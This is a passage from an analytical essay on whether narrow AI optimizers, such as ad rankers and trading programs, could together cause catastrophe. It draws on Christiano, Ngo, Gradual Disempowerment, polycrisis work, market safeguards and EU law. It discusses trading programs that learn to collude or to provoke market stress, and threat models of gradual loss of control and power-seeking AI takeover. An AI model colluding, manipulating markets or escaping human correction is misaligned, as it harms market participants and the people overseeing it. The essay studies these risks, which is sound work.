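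These are simulations, with far fewer traders and simpler choices than a real market. They show that a program with very limited actions and ordinary learning can develop a harmful strategy without being told to. The harm is a steady transfer of money and less accurate prices, which is very different from a crash.

### Circuit breakers, price limits and kill switches

Markets have more safeguards against their own programs than social media feeds do. Some apply before an order reaches the exchange. CME Group (2010) lists limits on credit and order size, and bands that reject prices too far from the current one. It said these all worked as designed on the day of the flash crash. That is believable, but it shows their weakness, because a program that divides 75,000 contracts into small orders can pass every check on an individual order.

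In November 2010, the SEC adopted a rule that requires brokers to have controls against mistaken orders and to cap their total exposure. Knight was already subject to the rule when its router failed.

Circuit breakers stop trading after a large price move. After the flash crash, US regulators added price bands for individual shares and lowered the threshold for halting the whole stock market to a 7% fall in the S&P 500. The index had fallen by more than 8% at its lowest point on May 6, so the new threshold would have stopped trading that day. A halt gives people time to find out whether there is any real news and buyers time to return. The five-second pause in 2010 suggests that even a short halt can help.

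But a halt in one market can cause trouble in another. In October 2016 the British pound fell by about 9% against the dollar within minutes, in a currency market that has no common circuit breaker. CME paused trading in its pound futures, and the Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks, later concluded that the pause may have made the fall worse, because other traders had been relying on the futures price. After 2010, CME had called for the same price limits across all share and futures markets, which would reduce this problem in those markets but not in currencies. CFA Institute's *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* also links extreme price moves to the division of trading among many venues, and concludes that reforms have not ruled out another flash crash with a different trigger.

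A kill switch cancels a firm's orders and stops it from sending more. Knight could have saved most of its money with one. A kill switch works best on a single faulty program, and can do harm if many firms use theirs at the same moment. During the flash crash, many firms stopped trading, which protected each of them but left almost nobody to buy shares. The Bank of England was exploring kill switches for AI trading in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* (2026).

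None of these safeguards would detect the collusion that Dou and colleagues describe. Circuit breakers respond to sudden price moves, but programs that collude by holding back trades move prices less. To detect the collusion, somebody would have to work out what the price should have been.

### What regulators have found

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) reported that fully autonomous AI trading did not yet appear to be widespread. Firms mostly used AI to predict prices, within systems of fixed rules and with people involved. One obstacle was a shortage of good data for unusual conditions, in which a neural network may do something unexpected. The Bank also cited an International Monetary Fund finding that more than half of the patents filed by high-frequency and algorithmic trading firms now relate to AI, so firms evidently expect autonomous trading to become more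 common.

The Bank warned that trading models "might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and act to make such events more likely, though it gave no example. This is Russell's argument about feeds applied to markets. All three of its conditions are easier to meet here, since orders definitely move prices, some traders definitely profit from volatility, and the profit arrives quickly enough for ordinary training to detect it. But a model would need to trade on a very large scale to create stress in a major market, and its owner would risk losing capital and being prosecuted.

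By 2026 the Bank's attention had moved to AI agents. In April, Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, told a parliamentary committee that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, though the risks could increase rapidly. Her letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), describes simulations to find out when trading agents would herd, and whether giving them different objectives could prevent it. Changing the objectives would be an attempt to fix the proxy itself, whereas circuit breakers only limit the damage. In June, Breeden warned that agents reacting in unison could amplify volatility and might require new rules (Constantin, 2026). In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, added collusion and the loss of willing buyers and sellers to these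 concerns (Jakubowski, 2026).

Many financial firms have begun using AI agents, though mostly with limits on their autonomy. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the results of an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator. Among the firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support human-controlled decisions, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all kinds of financial work, so they don't show how many of the agents place orders. The Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents limited in the most important financial functions.

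International bodies have so far focused on how individual firms manage AI. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, has drawn up 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly, including testing, oversight by managers and handling incidents. Such practices might well have saved Knight. They would have helped less in the flash crash, because most of the programs worked as their owners intended. The Financial Policy Committee warns that AI agents could cause trouble in the same way. The Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements are studying this risk in Project Logos, which lets AI agents manage portfolios in simulated markets.

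The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, individually and in groups. It treated the agents mainly as a source of cyber and operational risk. Its clearest recent example of trading that amplified a market move involved French government bonds, whose yields (the returns that investors demand) rose during 2026. Hedge funds that had borrowed heavily to make similar trades in several countries cut their positions, and the Bank's market contacts thought this had pushed yields up further. The effects on other countries' bonds were limited. The Bank attributed the amplification to borrowed money and did not mention any learning program.

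## Whether many narrow optimizers add up to a catastrophe, and whether it would be stopped

The selling program in the flash crash worked in one market, and Facebook's rankers work on one company's platforms. But Christiano's scenario has millions of optimizers throughout society, which together do what none could do alone. Ngo saw no good reason to expect millions of systems with simple goals to push in the same direction, and thought they would mostly cancel each other out.

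### How much cancels out

Suppose 10,000 systems each push some feature of society, such as how angry people are about politics, one unit up or down. If both directions are equally likely and the systems are independent, the typical net push (the standard deviation of the total) is √10,000, or 100 units. That is 1% of the total if they all pushed the same way, so Ngo is right in this case.

If the pushes of any two systems have a correlation of ρ, the typical net push of n systems is

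√(n + n(n − 1)ρ).

| Correlation | Net push of 10,000 systems | Net push of 1,000,000 systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 (1% of the maximum) | 1,000 (0.1%) |
| 0.01 | 1,005 (10%) | 100,000 (10%) |
| 0.1 | 3,160 (32%) | 316,000 (32%) |
| 1 | 10,000 (100%) | 1,000,000 (100%) |

A correlation of 0.1 between systems makes their net push about 32 times as large as it would be if they were independent, even though any two systems push the same way only 55% of the time instead of 50%. Adding more systems shrinks the net push as a share of the maximum if they are independent, but hardly changes that share if they are correlated.

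The effects of rival systems can cancel more completely than those of independent systems. If two rival campaigns' ads win equal numbers of votes, the election result doesn't change. But both campaigns' ads use up people's attention, so their effects on attention add up. Financial losses also add up when 10,000 companies each mislead their own customers about something different, because one customer's loss doesn't offset another's.

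The arithmetic leaves out the size of each system's effect. Ten thousand systems that all act in the same direction can still do very little if each has a tiny effect, and most of the feed experiments found small effects.

### What makes systems push the same way

Feeds and ad rankers are likely to push the same way because their owners all make money from attention. Two companies can write their rankers separately, share no data, and still both end up promoting hostile posts because those posts get replies. In his answer to Ngo, Christiano said that organizations that pursue easily measured goals are more successful and so come to control a growing share of resources. If he is right, systems that push the other way lose influence even when nobody coordinates against them.

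Sharing an algorithm is another cause. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own recruiters or with an algorithm available to both. Under fairly mild conditions, an algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm prefers it whatever the other does, even though the two firms would hire better people on average if neither used it.

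For example, suppose two firms choose in random order from many applicants, only one of whom is worth hiring. Each firm's recruiters independently rank that person first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 80% of the time. If both firms rely on recruiters, one of them hires the person 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²). If both use the algorithm, this falls to 80%, because whenever the algorithm misses the person, both firms do. Yet each firm is more likely to hire the person if it uses the algorithm, whichever method its rival uses. Its chance is 40% rather than 36% against a rival that uses the algorithm, and 56% rather than 42% against a rival that uses recruiters.

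The loss in this example is small for a general reason. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, extended the model to any number of firms and sources of advice. They proved that if every source is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than to reverse them, firms choosing for themselves get at least half the total value of the best possible arrangement. If sources can violate this condition badly enough, the loss has no upper limit. A ranker whose proxy has diverged from the true objective may violate it, since it tends to put worse options above better ones.

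Using different models doesn't guarantee different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the rankings had been independent.

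Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the pushes of 10,000 systems were as correlated as these errors, the net push would be about 3,200 to 5,500 with people in charge and 8,800 with the models. The comparison is crude because a forecasting error isn't a push on the world, but it suggests that human decisions were never close to independent, and that replacing people with models might roughly double the net push rather than multiply it by a hundred. Spiro found no sign that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters, though the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

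Meta also uses one large model, GEM, to train hundreds of smaller models that choose ads on Facebook, Instagram and its other services, so an error in GEM could reach all of them. Meta adjusts what the smaller models learn from GEM using recent results from each service. This should correct some errors, but not a flaw in the measure itself, such as counting clicks that people regret as successes.

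The evidence on trading agents is more mixed. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* cites an experiment in which runs of copying other traders appeared in 0–9% of language models' decisions, compared with roughly 20% of human professionals' decisions. But agents can act alike without copying one another. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three language models a fake headline, and all three sold everything they held. In a simulated market with 400 agents that behaved this way, one such headline caused a crash in every run. In another test without fake news, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. The standard trading pause for large US stocks never started in 300 runs with the headline, but automatic halts and loss limits outside the language model prevented both the headline crash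 and the deepening of the other crash.

### Christiano's slow-rolling catastrophe

These results concern sudden shocks, whereas *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes harm that builds up over years. In its example, someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether Alice would be good for society, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning makes tasks that can be solved by trial and error much easier, so Christiano expects measurable goals to gain influence relative to goals that are hard to measure.

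At first, people notice the failures, improve the measures and ban the worst abuses. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to repair by reasoning, so the repairs also come to depend on trial and error, with measurable goals of their own. Investors who try to use their profits to improve the world end up surrounded by advisers who only make them feel that they are succeeding. People get richer for a while, and informed observers disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Human values end up as one fairly weak influence on the future.

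This would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, because the loss of humanity's potential would be permanent. Christiano said in the comments under the essay that developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people, and that this was never the hard part of specifying a goal.

Carl Shulman, another researcher who writes about AI risk, replied that such a halfway state would be unstable. People with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to build better AI and to reverse harms such as manipulation by click-maximizing feeds, he argued, and if they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose control almost completely. Christiano accepted that the period he described might be short, but thought it was the last point at which people could still act. If Shulman is right, narrow optimizers can help create the dangerous period, but something else makes the loss of control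 permanent.

### What happens when institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation of how the loss could become permanent. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Companies have to make what people want because people have money, and people mostly have money because somebody needs their work. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, and past regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

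If AI does most of the work, that dependence disappears. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies can use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder to protect people's jobs or votes. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay prosperous but have less and less say, from a worse one in which they can't afford land, energy or food. The researchers consider either outcome an existential catastrophe if it is permanent.

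Optimizing the wrong measure plays only a small part in this argument. Kulveit and colleagues say that AI systems may follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. A feed that gets clicks by making people angry would be an example. But their main concern would remain even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

### Which steps need general systems

| Step towards catastrophe | Whether narrow systems could supply it |
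|---|---|
| Raising a measured result at the expense of unmeasured ones | Yes |
| Pushing in the same direction | Yes, if they share a goal, data or a model |
| Replacing most human work | Only if somebody keeps building new systems for new jobs |
| Defeating reform for many years | No, but their owners might |
| Making the loss permanent | Probably not without general systems or determined people |

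The third step is the least clear. In principle, thousands of narrow systems could each do one job and together do nearly all the work, as in Drexler's account of AI services. But when earlier machines took over weaving or arithmetic, people moved to other work. For narrow systems to keep doing nearly all the work, somebody would have to automate each new job about as fast as it appeared. If AI services did this, the collection would be general even if each service were narrow.

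Ad rankers and order programs can already contribute to the first two steps. Those two steps alone might cause a world-scale failure if their effects were large enough and reached something fragile, such as a banking system or a divided country close to war. For an existential catastrophe, the last two steps matter most, and narrow systems are worst at those.

### Harms that weaken the response

Separate harms might still become catastrophic together if some of them made the others harder to deal with. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) develops this argument. A polycrisis is a set of crises that interact, causing much more harm in total than they would have caused separately.

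Bales identifies four ways AI could reduce a society's ability to cope. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest. Repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, as Covid nearly exhausted British hospitals. Rich people could protect themselves from the damage and lose interest in fixing it. Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what is wrong.

Suppose a society can repair 10 units of harm a year and faces three problems that each cause 4 units. It can fully repair the harm from any two of them, but all three together leave 2 units unrepaired. If one of the problems also halves the society's capacity to repair harm, 7 units are left, more than three times as much, even though that problem would have been manageable on its own.

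Bales then describes three routes to existential catastrophe: extreme concentration of power, a gradual loss of control to competing AI systems, and a takeover by power-seeking AI. He claims only that these are plausible enough to investigate. He also sets aside the ways AI could help a society cope, so his argument can't show that the harmful interactions would outweigh the helpful ones.

Narrow optimizers could cause some of the harms on his list. A feed can carry disinformation to the people most likely to respond to it, and a trading accident can use up a government's time and money. Most of the other harms, including advice on biological weapons and mass unemployment, would come from more general systems. Facial recognition is an exception. It is about as narrow as an ad ranker, and it could help a dictatorship stay in power indefinitely, which Bales would count as an existential catastrophe.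 But the dictator would want that result, so the cause would be misuse rather than a badly chosen measure.

### Whether people would stop it

Ngo argues that an unprecedented harm should create unprecedented support for stopping it, though he admits that societies don't always stop harmful uses of technology. The response to the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer is a good example in his favor. Two chemists warned about them in 1974, governments agreed to cut production in 1987, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Cutting production was easier because only a few companies made the chemicals and substitutes were available.

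Climate change is a less encouraging example. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) uses it to explain how Christiano's catastrophe might go uncorrected. Each company does better in the short run by continuing as before, and profitable industries lobby against new rules. People can also reasonably disagree for a long time about whether there is a problem.

Official statistics may not reveal the problem either, because they may be the figures that the systems are raising. Ngo replies that a heavily automated economy would also provide many more measurements and better tools for analyzing them, so people would have to be very confused to miss a disaster. This argument is persuasive for deaths, hunger or a collapse in trade, which an ad ranker has no means of hiding. It is less persuasive for a slow loss of human influence over the future, which no regularly published statistic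 measures.

Harm can be hard to stop whether it is fast or slow. A market crash happens too quickly for people to respond, so the response has to be automatic and in place beforehand. Slow harm leaves time to act but seldom seems urgent. Clarke thinks faster climate change might have produced more cooperation, but that very fast changes from AI could leave us with only one serious warning.

Clarke also worries that society could become too dependent on AI to give it up. If research showed that electricity would make the distant future worse, people would probably look for ways to modify the grid rather than abandon it. A society that had closed its medical and law schools because AI had taken over those professions would have similar difficulty abandoning AI. Ad rankers are much easier to live without. Participants in the 2020 experiments managed without the ranked feed, and a permanent switch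 would mainly hurt the platform. Markets depend more heavily on trading programs, as the flash crash showed when many of them stopped.

Even a harm that people notice and stop may leave permanent damage. Exchanges can cancel trades, but nobody can undo a massacre or a war. A worldwide failure of this kind would be terrible but not existential, because the survivors can rebuild and change the systems responsible. A catastrophe is existential only if it kills everyone or something keeps preventing recovery.

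Two of Clarke's historical examples help show what that something could be. In New Zealand, Māori tribes each gained from trading land for guns and tools, but collectively they lost control of the country. Unlike narrow optimizers, the British settlers and soldiers were people with plans, and they made that loss last through broken agreements, confiscation and war.

Farming spread without an opponent of that kind. It may have made the average person less healthy for thousands of years, although the evidence from skeletons is disputed. Farmers outnumbered and displaced hunter-gatherers, and the larger population couldn't go back to hunting. This is the best precedent for a lasting loss caused by competition and dependence alone, but the loss left humanity with most of its potential.

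Clarke, like Ngo, doubts that a narrow system would run a long campaign against correction, but thinks a police program that minimizes each day's complaints might still give better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system could divide its opponents or undermine research into better measures. Ngo's confidence in social correction is therefore most reasonable for narrow systems, provided their owners don't resist correction on their behalf.

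### Two European laws

The European Union has tried to control large-scale harm from algorithms, and two of its laws use the phrase "systemic risk" in different ways. The AI Act reserves the phrase for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks competently. It presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer then has to test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

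A model that only predicts clicks isn't general-purpose, however large it is. Meta trains GEM on several thousand of the latest chips (Meta, 2026), but computing power alone wouldn't bring it under the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the largest social media platforms' recommender systems to the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, but the final law left them out. The Act does ban some manipulative AI systems that cause significant harm, whether they are narrow or general.

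The Digital Services Act covers much of what the AI Act leaves out. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Every year, these platforms have to assess and then reduce the risks their services create, including risks to elections, public health, children and fundamental rights. The assessments have to cover how the platforms recommend posts and select ads. The platforms also have to pay for independent audits, give approved researchers access to data and offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling.

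The AI Act's systemic-risk duties depend on something like breadth, while the Digital Services Act's depend on reach. Reach is the better test for ad rankers, because their danger comes from the number of people they affect. But each platform assesses its own service, so a small harm that every platform causes could look minor in every assessment. The Digital Services Act partly addresses this by requiring EU regulators to publish a yearly report on the most common risks. Neither law's systemic-risk duties cover an ordinary program that places trading orders, which falls under the EU's rules on algorithmic trading.

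Enforcement has started slowly. The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act until August 2026. It issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, when it ordered X to pay €120 million for misleading verification badges, a poor public archive of ads and obstacles to researchers. None of these violations concerned the effects of X's ranker, although the poor archive and the obstacles to researchers make those effects harder to study. Later that month, the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country.

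In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the law through addictive features, including endless scrolling, autoplay and highly personalized recommendations. TikTok had by then been available worldwide for more than seven years.
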